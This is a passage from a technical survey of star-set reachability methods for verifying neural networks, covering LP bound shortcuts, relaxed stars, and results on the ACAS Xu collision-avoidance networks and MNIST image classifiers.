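max Vᵢα ≤ d·y + max (Vᵢ − yᵀC)α

where the maximum on the left is over the star and the one on the right lets each variable range over its own interval. The right-hand side needs no LP, and it is a valid bound even if the weights are not the best ones.

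The earlier one-input example shows the effect. Its output is f = α₂ − 0.5α₁, with α₁ between −1 and 1 and α₂ between 0 and 1, and its true minimum is 0. The best weights are 0.5 for α₂ ≥ 0 and 0.5 for α₂ ≥ α₁. Suppose the solver stops early, with 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the weighted constraints from f gives

f ≥ α₂ − 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ − 0.4(α₂ − α₁) = 0.1α₂ − 0.1α₁ ≥ −0.1

The lower bound is −0.1 instead of 0, so it is slightly loose but still sound.

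For the final safety check, the solver has to show that the star's constraints and the unsafe conditions cannot all hold at once. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) describes a GPU solver designed to return either an optimal solution or a certificate that the constraints contradict each other. For a star, this certificate is a set of non-negative weights that combines the constraints into an impossible inequality, such as 0 ≤ −1. The verifier can check it with one matrix product.

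## Solving fewer linear programs

Faster solvers reduce the time each LP takes, but a verifier can also skip many LPs. The triangle relaxation needs accurate values of l and u only for unstable neurons. For a stable neuron, the sign of the pre-activation is enough, and a quick estimate of these bounds can often establish it without changing the result. Relaxed stars also use estimates for some unstable neurons, which can loosen the over-approximation.

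### Estimates from the predicate variables

Each predicate variable αⱼ has an interval from aⱼ to bⱼ. If the input set is a box, the intervals of the first variables are already known. For any other polytope, the program finds them once, by solving two LPs per input variable. A variable added for an unstable neuron lies between 0 and the upper bound u of that neuron's pre-activation.

If we ignore every predicate row that ties variables together, the pre-activation of neuron i lies between

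cᵢ + Σⱼ min(Vᵢⱼaⱼ, Vᵢⱼbⱼ) and cᵢ + Σⱼ max(Vᵢⱼaⱼ, Vᵢⱼbⱼ)

This takes one pass along a row of V and needs no LP.

Tran and colleagues use these estimates in the ImageStar method to avoid the millions of LPs that a large image would otherwise need. For each layer, the program

1. estimates the range of every neuron
2. treats a neuron as stable, without an LP, if its estimated range does not cross zero
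3. solves two LPs for each remaining neuron.

The final star is the same as if the program had solved every LP. The estimated range always contains the LP range, so any neuron that is stable over the estimated range is also stable over the LP range.

In the earlier example with two unstable neurons, the star has outputs α₃ and α₄, each between 0 and 2. The table lists three possible neurons in the next layer.

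| Pre-activation | Estimated range | LP range | LPs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₃ + α₄ + 0.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0 |
| α₃ + α₄ − 3.5 | −3.5 to 0.5 | −3.5 to −0.5 | 2 |
| α₃ − α₄ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 |

The program solves four LPs instead of six. The second neuron is also stable, but the estimate doesn't show this because it includes the case where both outputs equal 2, which the predicate excludes.

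Estimates also help with max-pooling. In an example from the ImageStar paper, a patch has the pixel values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The first pixel is at least 2, so the last two never exceed it, and the program can discard them without solving an LP. The new variable β then needs three rows instead of five: β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

### The zonotope prefilter

Bak and colleagues apply the same idea to exact analysis. They pair each star with an outer zonotope, which contains it, and pass both sets through the same affine maps. When the exact method splits a star, it doesn't apply the new constraint to the zonotope, so the zonotope still contains each piece. To avoid unnecessary LPs without loosening the result, the verifier first computes a neuron's range over the zonotope, and solves LPs over the star only if this range crosses zero.

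The zonotope can share the star's centre and basis vectors, so it needs only an interval for each variable. In exact analysis, its ranges therefore equal the estimates from the formula above.

These intervals become too wide after several splits, because each split removes part of the star. Bak and colleagues shrink them with a step called contraction. In the background section's example, the second neuron is inactive when α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1. Since both variables lie between −1 and 1, this inequality limits α₁ to [−1, 0] and α₂ to [0, 1]. Contraction can use the new inequality alone, which needs no LP, or find the tightest intervals with two LPs per variable. The version without LPs was faster overall, although its intervals can be wider.

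Contraction would not tighten the approximate star's intervals. The new rows never exclude values of the old variables, and if u comes from an LP, the new variable can take every value from 0 to u.

Bak and colleagues avoid solving more LPs by storing one point of each star. If the neuron's pre-activation is positive at that point, the verifier computes only the lower bound. The neuron is stable if this bound is zero or more, and unstable if it is negative, because the stored point proves that positive values are possible. One LP is therefore enough unless the pre-activation at the stored point is exactly zero. After a split, the LP solution where the pre-activation had the opposite sign becomes the stored point for one of the new pieces.

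The approximate star gains less from a sample, because the triangle needs both l and u, so an unstable neuron still requires two LPs. A sample can save one LP for a stable neuron that the filter missed. In the table above, the input (0, 0) gives the second neuron a pre-activation of −3.5, so the program would compute the upper bound first, get −0.5, and stop.

Bak and colleagues tested these savings on 180 aircraft collision-avoidance problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. Their basic depth-first search solved about 120. With the zonotope filter and stored samples, it solved about 145, though part of this gain came from a better way of using LPs to test signs. Computing the ranges for a whole layer before splitting made the search slightly faster, because a neuron stable before a split stays stable in both pieces.

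**An outer zonotope for the approximate star.** Link notes in a bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University that prefilters speed up both exact and over-approximate analysis. For the approximate star, the outer zonotope can use DeepZ's parallelogram at each unstable neuron, which contains the triangle, so the zonotope still contains the star.

The ranges this zonotope gives can differ from those computed from the predicate variables' intervals. In the earlier one-input example, the zonotope gives a tighter range for the output f, while the intervals give a tighter range for the hidden neuron h₁. A program can compute both ranges and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

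A tool can also apply the filter to the whole problem. *Verification Methods*, a guide from VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt group that develops NNV, recommends the zonotope method as a quick check before more precise methods. If the zonotope is enough to prove the network safe, the tool doesn't need to build a star.

### Relaxed stars

The filters still leave two LPs for every unstable neuron. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that lets the user choose what percentage of the LPs to solve. In NNV, a relaxation factor r between 0 and 1 controls this percentage. According to VeriVITAL's *Adding New Reachability Methods*, r is the fraction of unstable neurons that get interval bounds instead of LPs. At r = 0, the method is the ordinary approximate star, and at r = 1 it computes every intermediate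 range without LPs.

The program also needs a rule for choosing which neurons get the LPs. NNV3 offers these two, among others:

- **By range:** the neurons with the widest estimated intervals, u − l, come first.
- **By area:** the neurons with the largest estimated triangles come first. A triangle's area is −lu/2.

The two rules can rank neurons differently. Suppose neuron A has an estimated range of −0.1 to 4 and neuron B has a range of −1.5 to 1.5. A comes first when ranked by range, with a width of 4.1 against 3, but B comes first when ranked by area, with 1.125 against 0.2.

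Neither rule measures how much solving the LPs would tighten a neuron's estimated range. If A's true lower bound is 0, an LP would show that A is stable and needs no triangle. If B's estimate is already exact, solving its two LPs would not improve it. The rules also don't account for how strongly each neuron affects the output.

**What a looser range does to one neuron.** Take a next-layer neuron with pre-activation x = α₃ + α₄ − 2 in the example above. The estimated range is −2 to 2, while the LPs give −2 to 1. The upper side of the triangle is

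y ≤ (x + 2)/3 with the LP range, and y ≤ (x + 2)/2 with the estimate.

At x = 0, the largest allowed output rises from about 0.67 to 1, and the triangle's area doubles from 1 to 2. The relaxed star's predicate still limits x to at most 1, so the upper bound on y is 1.5. This is looser than the full star's bound of 1 but tighter than the interval bound of 2. (The network's true output here is always 0, because the two earlier outputs never sum to more than 2.)

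The looser range also widens any estimate in later layers that uses the new variable, whose interval is now 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. This can make more neurons appear unstable. For example, if the program skips the LPs for α₃ + α₄ − 3.5, it adds a variable and three rows for a neuron that is actually stable. Skipping an LP therefore saves time immediately but can make later LPs larger.

### Segmentation networks

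A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example to separate road from pavement, so its output is much larger than an image classifier's. Tran, Pal and colleagues tested relaxed stars on M2NIST, a dataset whose images each contain several handwritten digits. For an image of 64 × 84 pixels and 11 classes, the network has 59,136 outputs. Checking each pixel's correct class against the other ten can require up to 53,760 comparisons, in addition to the LPs solved for the network's layers.

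Robustness is also harder to define when there are thousands of labels. Tran and colleagues measure the percentage of pixels whose label provably cannot change, and a robust version of intersection-over-union. Intersection-over-union is a standard accuracy score. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either.

A network's design affects how easily the method can verify it. Tran and colleagues combined average-pooling, transposed convolutions (which enlarge an image) and few ReLU layers, and obtained accurate networks that were also more robust and easier to verify. This fits how stars work, since average-pooling and transposed convolution are affine maps, which a star passes through exactly without gaining variables. Max-pooling can add both variables and LPs.

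Relaxation significantly reduced verification time for networks, including some classifiers, whose ReLU layers took up most of that time. The saving depends on the share of time spent on the ReLU layers' LPs. If these LPs all take equally long, skipping half of them saves 45% of the total time when they account for 90% of it, but only 15% when they account for 30%.

Relaxation does not solve the memory problem, because the star keeps its basis matrix and may gain extra variables. The M2NIST tutorial in VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation* uses r = 0.5 and changes each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the tutorial, even relaxed stars may be impractical for larger networks. NNV's star method and the verifier α,β-CROWN both ran out of memory on five segmentation networks with 5.5 to 65.9 million parameters, one of them for M2NIST. For such networks, NNV offers a probabilistic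 sampling method instead.

### When relaxation costs proofs

Tumlin and colleagues compared the full approximate star with a relaxed star on three sets of problems. The relaxed star ranked neurons by range and used r = 0.5. Two of the sets test properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the third, RL, tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The table also includes a MathWorks tool that uses interval bounds.

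| Problems | Method | Proved safe | Violated | Unknown | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft property 3 (20) | Full star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.69 s |
| Aircraft property 3 (20) | Relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0.30 s |
| Aircraft property 3 (20) | Intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0.06 s |
| Aircraft property 4 (20) | Full star | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0.90 s |
| Aircraft property 4 (20) | Relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0.30 s |
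| Aircraft property 4 (20) | Intervals | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0.07 s |
| RL (50) | Full star | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0.14 s |
| RL (50) | Relaxed star | 32 | 14 | 4 | 0.08 s |
| RL (50) | Intervals | 20 | 11 | 19 | 0.04 s |

On the aircraft problems, relaxation saved less than a second per case and lost nearly all the proofs. On RL, it cut the mean time by about 43% and lost none. (The paper's text mentions a reduced verification rate for the relaxed star, which fits the aircraft results but not RL.)

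The most likely explanation is that the safe RL cases have wider safety margins. A proof succeeds if the computed bound does not reach the unsafe threshold. If an output is unsafe at 5 or more and its true maximum is 1, an upper bound of 3 is enough for a proof, but if the true maximum is 4.9, overestimating it by 0.1 prevents one. Intervals alone proved 20 of the RL cases but none of the aircraft cases, which suggests that many RL cases have wide margins. The exact star method proved 32 RL cases, the same number as the approximate star, so even the error from the triangle relaxation prevented few proofs there, if any.

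The depth of the aircraft networks probably matters too. If every neuron in a layer is unstable, the next layer's estimates are the same as those from interval arithmetic, and their errors can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron has 50 inputs between 0 and u, half with weight 0.2 and half with weight −0.2. The estimated range of its pre-activation is −5u to 5u, so the upper limit grows fivefold per layer. From the first hidden layer to the sixth, it grows by a factor of 3,125. Solving LPs for half the neurons would limit this growth, but the results would depend on triangles that earlier estimates had enlarged.

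Trying a relaxed star first and running the full star only on the unknown cases can save time if few enough cases are unknown. If the full star takes its average time on those cases, this would reduce the total for RL from 7.0 to about 4.6 seconds. For aircraft property 3, it would increase the total from 13.8 to about 17.7 seconds, because the full star would still have to run on 17 of the 20 cases.

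In the NNV3 test on a residual network described earlier, the relaxed star used the area ranking with r = 0.5 and lost no proofs. The two rules were tested on different problems, so this does not show that area is the better rule.

### Finding ranges without LPs

DeepPoly's back-substitution can also replace LPs for finding ranges. Choi and colleagues developed RStar, which uses it but keeps the star's constraints. They designed RStar for networks with smooth activation functions (sigmoid and tanh) instead of ReLU. The most precise version, RStar4, uses up to four linear constraints per neuron. It was on average 51 times faster than the full star and verified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly. On the networks for handwritten digits, the full star verified at most 17% more images than RStar4.

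The fastest version, RStar0, keeps only an interval for each neuron's output. It was up to 3,528 times faster than the full star, but it verified only two cases on one small network for colour photographs. The gap between the two versions shows how much the extra constraints help even when no LP computes the ranges. For ReLU networks, the equivalent of RStar4 is the star described earlier that builds its triangles from DeepPoly's bounds.

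Another approach is to store the set's corners and read each neuron's range directly from them, as the background section did by hand. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) uses such a representation for exact analysis, then combines it with an over-approximation. The combined method was about five times faster than the exact one and used half the memory.

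Storing corners works poorly for the approximate star because each triangle the program adds turns most existing corners into two, one on the triangle's lower boundary and one on its upper side. Twenty unstable neurons could multiply the number of corners by about a million.

### Removing predicate variables

Skipping LPs reduces their number but not their size. Making the remaining LPs smaller would require removing predicate variables, and no method for doing this has become standard for stars. Tumlin and colleagues list exact, approximate, abs-dom and relaxed star methods for NNV3, none of which merges or removes old variables. StarV does remove them for recurrent networks, but loses dependencies as a result.

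The two-neuron star shows the difficulty. Its outputs are α₃ and α₄, and its basis matrix no longer uses the input variables α₁ and α₂. Later layers need to know only which pairs (α₃, α₄) are possible. A program could handle the input variables in three ways:

| Treatment of α₁ and α₂ | Variables | Rows | Upper bound on α₃ + α₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Remove them exactly | 2 | 5 | 3 |
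| Drop every row that links variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Exact removal leaves the square 0 ≤ α₃, α₄ ≤ 2 with one corner cut off by α₃ + α₄ ≤ 3. It keeps all the information required for later layers, but the star can no longer be used to find an input as a candidate counterexample.

The standard algorithm for exact removal, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, combines every row that limits a variable from above with every row that limits it from below. In the example, three rows limit α₁ from above and three from below, so removing it replaces six rows with nine. Many of the new rows are redundant here, and only five remain once both input variables are gone. But with 50 rows on each side, removing one variable would replace 100 rows with 2,500, and further removals could multiply the number of rows again.

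Zonotopes are easier to shrink because they have no such constraint rows. A common way to limit a zonotope's size is to replace several basis vectors with a box that contains their combined effect. Doing the same to a star means discarding or loosening the rows that involve the merged variables, and those rows make the star tighter than a zonotope.

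## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Much of the evidence about the approximate star comes from the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. These networks are small enough for exact analysis, so researchers know which properties hold and can count how many of them an over-approximation fails to prove.

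### The benchmark

The designers of ACAS Xu first produced a 2 GB lookup table that gives the best advice for each situation. Bak and colleagues explain that 45 neural networks compress this table to 3 MB. The compression is not exact, so someone has to check that the networks still give sensible advice.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

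The choice of network depends on two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes the networks as a 5 × 9 array, with a row for each previous advisory and a column for each time value. Network 2-8 is in row 2, column 8.

The benchmark has ten properties, but most comparisons use the first four.

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
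|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is far away and much slower | The score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | The same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score |
| 3 | The intruder is directly ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score |
| 4 | The intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score |

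Properties 3 and 4 therefore require the system to tell the aircraft to turn. An output is unsafe if the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any of the other four scores. These four linear inequalities must all hold at once, so the final safety check on a star takes a single LP. The proof succeeds if some fixed weighted average of the four turn scores is always lower than the score for clear of conflict, even if no single turn scores lower everywhere. The LP finds the weights.

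The size of the input set differs greatly between properties. Properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. Property 4 also fixes the relative heading at zero, so only four inputs vary. Properties 1 and 2 allow any angle and any heading. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that its exact method did not beat ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, on property 1 because the large input range creates a great many linear regions.

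### Seventeen safe cases

In their 2019 paper on star reachability, Tran and colleagues compared three over-approximations on 17 cases that exact analysis had proved safe. The table uses the standard property numbers.

| Property | Safe cases | Proved by zonotope | Proved by abs-dom | Proved by approximate star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
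| Total | 17 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The star method proved every case that either of the other methods proved. Its three failures were all on property 3, for networks 1-3, 2-3 and 5-1.

The 2019 paper lists these failures under property 2 because its properties 2 and 3 are the standard properties 3 and 4. The verdicts confirm this numbering because the paper marks five networks as safe on its property 2, and Bak and colleagues found that all five violate the standard property 2.

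The zonotope method typically took about 0.07 seconds, while abs-dom and the star each took about 6 seconds because both solve LPs, which the original DeepPoly does not. On these networks, abs-dom produced eight fewer proofs than the star and was barely faster.

The exact runs used 90 processor cores and the approximate runs used one, so their times are not directly comparable. On property 4 with network 2-8, the exact method took 31 seconds on 90 cores and 790 seconds on one core. The approximate star method took 7.5 seconds on one core, about 4 times faster than the 90-core exact run and over 100 times faster than the single-core exact run.

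The exact method can also find every input that causes a violation, which the approximate star cannot do. Tran and colleagues tested network 2-8 on a modified property that it violates, and 60 of the 421 stars in the exact output set reached the unsafe region. Because each star is still expressed in terms of the original inputs, the program could describe all the violating inputs in about a second.

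### All 45 networks on two properties

Tran and colleagues ran a larger test on four cores for their 2020 paper on the NNV tool. Properties 3 and 4 each hold on 42 networks and fail on the other three.

| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Property 3: total time | Property 4: proved safe | Property 4: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |
| abs-dom | 19 | 72 s | 0 | 7 s |
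| Approximate star | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |

(The paper's summary table gives 10 proofs for abs-dom on property 3, but its text and its list of individual results both give 19.)

The approximate star proved 61 of the 84 safe cases, or 73%. On property 3, it proved none of the nine safe networks for which the exact method produced more than 8,000 stars, but it proved 29 of the other 33. This makes sense because a set that splits into many pieces usually crosses the bend of many ReLUs, and each crossing adds a triangle with its own error. The link between star count and failure is weaker on property 4. The approximate star failed on the three networks with the most stars, but also on network 3-8, which had only 542.

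The approximate star tends to fail on the cases where a substitute for exact analysis would help most. The exact method needed at most about 30 seconds on four cores for each of the 61 cases that the approximate star proved.

Abs-dom proved property 3 for networks 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3, while the approximate star returned "unknown". This is hard to explain, because a star whose ranges all come from LPs cannot be looser than abs-dom. At least one of the implementations probably did not work exactly as described.

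The star method also proved fewer of the 16 cases that the two papers share, 7 in 2020 compared with 13 in 2019. The input sets may have differed. Exact analysis of the same input set should produce the same number of stars, but for network 2-8 on property 4 it produced 421 in 2019 and 1,805 in 2020. A smaller input set in 2019 would have made the proofs easier, so that year's result of 14 out of 17 may overstate the method's performance.

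### Why the approximate star proved only 68 of 180

Bak and colleagues tested all 45 networks on all four properties, 180 cases in total. NNV's approximate star method verified 68. The exact mode of nnenum, running 12 threads on a laptop, settled all 180 in less than ten minutes each.

The exact method was also quick on the 68 cases that the approximate star could verify. The largest difference was on property 3 with network 3-3, where exact analysis took 3.1 seconds and the approximation took 1.2. Bak and colleagues concluded that over-approximating with a single set has little benefit on this benchmark.

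This seems to contradict the 2019 result, but several differences between the tests explain most of the gap.

**Unsafe cases.** All 17 cases in the 2019 comparison were safe, but 45 of the 180 are violations, 39 of them on property 2. An approximate star by itself can only answer "unknown" for a violation, as VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* confirms. The star could therefore have proved at most 135 cases safe, and 68 is about half of that.

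Only one of the 17 cases came from properties 1 and 2, which have the large input sets. The 180 cases include 51 safe ones from these two properties. If the star method proved the same 61 cases on properties 3 and 4 as in the 2020 NNV paper, it proved only 7 of these 51.

Antal and colleagues (2023) tested ten networks on property 2. Their exact method produced between 114,155 and 679,523 output stars and took between 2 and 18 hours. Their over-approximation kept one star and took between 16 minutes and an hour, but it could not have settled these cases, because all ten networks violate the property.

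**A faster exact method.** The optimisations in the previous section removed most of the exact method's speed disadvantage. On property 4 with network 2-8, which took 790 seconds on one core in 2019, nnenum took about 3 seconds with one thread. The three cases that the approximate star failed to prove in 2019 took nnenum 3 or 4 seconds each with 12 threads. On all 17 cases, nnenum's exact analysis was faster than the approximate star had been in 2019, although it used more cores and different software.

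On property 9, which applies to a single network, NNV's exact method took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88. Both explored 338,600 paths, where a path is one combination of active and inactive neurons, so the speed-up did not come from exploring fewer paths.

For unsafe cases, nnenum also saves time by following each path to the end before starting the next, so it can stop at the first real violation. It found a violation of property 2 on network 2-7 in 0.9 seconds. Antal and colleagues needed 18 hours on the same network because they computed the whole output set before checking it.

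Bak and colleagues' conclusion applies only to a single over-approximation. They name Neurify the clear winner on property 1. This verifier computes interval-based bounds and splits the problem when they are too loose. It took 22 seconds on network 4-6, compared with 408 for nnenum's exact mode. The score for clear of conflict can be far below the limit of 1,500, so a loose bound may prove the property, while exact enumeration must explore every path however wide the margin. Bak and colleagues also find the property odd, because the system compares scores with each other and never uses their absolute size.

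### The 2026 results

Results from NNV's newest release are more favourable to the approximate star. In the NNV3 paper of September 2026, Tumlin and colleagues ran both star methods on 20 cases for each property, with a 900-second limit per case.

| Property | Method | Proved safe | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 s |
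| 3 | Approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| 4 | Exact star | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 s |
| 4 | Approximate star | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 s |

On property 3, the approximate star proved two more cases than the exact method, which timed out on nine. The exact method's mean times must leave out the timeouts, since nine cases at 900 seconds each would alone bring the mean across 20 cases to 405 seconds. Including timeouts, the exact runs on property 3 took about 8,700 seconds in total, compared with 14 seconds for the approximate star.

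But the timeouts probably reflect NNV3's implementation or settings, because earlier programs didn't time out. The approximate star's counts on the first 20 networks exactly match its 2020 results for both properties, so these are probably the same cases. In 2020, NNV's own exact method finished each case in less than seven minutes on four cores, and nnenum took at most 12 seconds.

If the cases are the same, the approximate star has not become tighter or consistently faster since 2020. Its mean time fell from 1.1 to 0.7 seconds on property 3 but rose from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds on property 4, even though the later tests ran on a newer processor.

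For NNV3 users, the approximate star is still the sensible method to try first. On property 3 it settles 13 of the 20 cases in 14 seconds total, counting three violations that the tool confirms by running the network on sample inputs. The exact method is then needed only for the other seven, though these are likely to be slow. In the 2020 results, the seven unknown cases had the most stars among the first 20 networks, so they are probably among the nine that timed out.

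### What a five-input benchmark can show

ACAS Xu is a good test of tightness because exact analysis can settle every case. When an over-approximation returns "unknown" on a safe network, the cause must be approximation error. On a larger network with no exact answer, an "unknown" could also come from a real violation. The ACAS Xu networks also have six hidden layers, which is deep enough for errors to build up.

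The benchmark is a poor guide to whether exact analysis is practical elsewhere, because having only five inputs limits how often a set can split. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary. In five dimensions, 50 such cuts can create at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

pieces, where the terms count the ways of choosing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the 50 cuts. With 50 or more inputs, the limit rises to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so low dimension no longer prevents an exponential number of stars.

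Dividing the input set is also practical because these networks have few inputs. Cutting each of five input intervals into four gives 1,024 boxes, and a verifier can analyse each one separately with much tighter bounds. ERAN, the tool that contains the original DeepZ and DeepPoly, does this for property 9, using 6,300 regions. The approach is impractical for a 784-pixel image, where halving the range of each pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

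Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their optimisations too closely to these networks. They argue that the benchmark is still fairly representative of networks for control tasks, which tend to have similar sizes and few inputs. It is also still in use, and MathWorks's MATLAB documentation includes a worked example that verifies ACAS Xu networks with α,β-CROWN.

They do not extend their conclusion to image networks. Their exact method could handle networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs if the changes to the image were small enough, but the number of paths quickly became too large. For those networks, they expect over-approximation combined with refinement to work best.

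## Image classifiers, from handwritten digits to VGG

Exact analysis rarely finishes on image classifiers, which have far more inputs than the collision-avoidance networks. Experiments on them therefore mostly compare the approximate star with other over-approximations, and the true number of safe cases is usually unknown.

### The largest change each method can prove safe

In their 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues trained five fully connected networks on MNIST, each with 98% accuracy. Each network has a single output, whose value should be the digit in the image. They took one image of a one, allowed every pixel to change by up to δ, and searched for the largest δ at which each method could prove that the label stays the same. The search was accurate to 0.0001.

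| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | abs-dom | Approximate star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
| N2 | 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |
| N3 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 |
| N4 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| N5 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

On all three networks with several hidden layers, the star beats abs-dom by 4% to 6% and the zonotope by 4% to 24%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its best result, 0.0101, is about 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

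On N1, the exact method proved the network safe up to δ = 0.0058 before running out of memory. The largest δ that the approximate star proved safe is therefore at least 0.0010 below the true limit, a gap at least five times as large as its lead over the other two methods. On the other four networks, the exact method timed out after one hour.

All three methods tie on the networks with one hidden layer, partly because the input set is a box, so even the zonotope formula gives exact ranges for that layer. They therefore all use the same bounds l and u, and there is no second hidden layer where looser ranges could enlarge the relaxation.

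The star can be tighter than DeepPoly even when both use the same neuron ranges, as it was on the earlier one-input network that computes |x|/2, which also has a single hidden layer. But the lower line that DeepPoly drops probably matters less for these image classifiers. Over a box centred on an image, each first-layer range is centred on the neuron's value at that image. DeepPoly's area rule keeps y ≥ x if that value is positive and y ≥ 0 if it is negative. The kept line is exact at the original image and becomes loose only where a change to the image pushes the pre-activation past zero. If abs-dom follows the same rule, it should lose little precision.

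The zonotope's lower line is usually loose even at the original image, so its tie needs another explanation. Perhaps only a small share of the neurons were unstable at changes of about 0.003, and the remaining differences were too small for the search to detect. The table is not enough to confirm this, and it covers only one image.

### From stars to ImageStars

The networks above treat an image as a plain list of numbers. Most image classifiers instead use convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Tran and colleagues introduced ImageStars for convolutional networks in 2020.

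Convolution is an affine map, so an ImageStar passes through it exactly. The program convolves the centre image with the filter and adds the layer's offset, convolves each basis image without the offset, and leaves the predicate unchanged. Suppose a 2 × 2 patch has 0 and 4 + α in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row. Take a filter with weights 1 and 1 above −1 and 0, and an offset of −1. The result is

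0 + (4 + α) − 2 − 1 = 1 + α

The 1 comes from the centre image, and the coefficient of α comes from the basis image. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, is also affine.

Max-pooling is not affine. With α between −2 and 2, the largest value in this patch is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 otherwise, so the exact method splits the set at α = −1. With 2 × 2 patches, each output value can multiply the number of ImageStars by up to four. The approximate method avoids the split by adding the variable β described earlier, whose only upper limit in this patch is β ≤ 6. This constant limit is looser than necessary, since at α = −2 the ImageStar allows values up to 6 although the true maximum is 3.

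A sloping limit like the upper side of the ReLU triangle would be tighter. The maximum equals 3 + ReLU(1 + α), and the triangle for that ReLU gives

β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α

This is exact at both ends of the range and at most 0.75 too high in between. Each uncertain max-pooling patch can therefore add more error than a ReLU with a similar range.

### One hundred digits with darkened pixels

Tran and colleagues tested ImageStars on three convolutional MNIST networks, named small, medium and large. For each network, they used 100 correctly classified images and a "brightening attack", which despite its name darkens pixels in this test. Every pixel whose brightness x is at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, may take any value from 0 to δx.

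With d = 240, the attack affects 25 pixels per image on average. At δ = 0.015, each of these pixels can vary only between 0 and about 3.8. The network therefore has to recognise a digit whose brightest pixels are almost black, and the original image is not in the input set. Raising δ widens each pixel's range, and lowering d makes the attack affect more pixels.

The table compares the approximate star with NNV's DeepPoly-style method, abs-dom, which the ImageStar paper calls the polytope method. All rows use d = 240, and the times appear to be totals for the 100 images.

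| Network | δ | Proved by abs-dom | Proved by star | abs-dom time | Star time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 72 | 73 | 18 s | 26 s |
| Small | 0.010 | 67 | 72 | 34 s | 64 s |
| Small | 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 0.005 | 69 | 90 | 302 s | 103 s |
| Medium | 0.010 | 49 | 89 | 1,451 s | 705 s |
| Medium | 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 0.005 | 81 | 99 | 1,872 s | 123 s |
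| Large | 0.010 | out of memory | 99 | – | 477 s |
| Large | 0.015 | out of memory | 99 | – | 1,523 s |

The star method proved more cases than the other in every setting where both methods finished, including those with fewer darkened pixels. At δ = 0.015, it proved 71 cases to the other's 65 on the small network and 88 to 38 on the medium one. NNV's zonotope method did not prove any of the networks robust.

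The star's results change with d but barely with δ. On the small network at δ = 0.015, it proved 87 cases with d = 250 and 71 with d = 240, probably because blacking out more pixels makes the network misclassify more images, and no sound method can prove those cases. If so, the star proved nearly every case that was safe. In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues repeated the test with a newer implementation, which proved 73 cases on the small network with d = 240 for each of the three values of δ.

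The star method's running time is much more sensitive to δ. On the medium network, tripling δ made the method 24 times slower but reduced the number of proofs by only two.

### Is the star faster than DeepPoly?

Tran and colleagues conclude that the star is faster than DeepPoly on the larger networks, as well as tighter. On the large network, they report that it was 16.65 times faster on average across the five settings in which abs-dom finished. Abs-dom ran out of memory in the other four.

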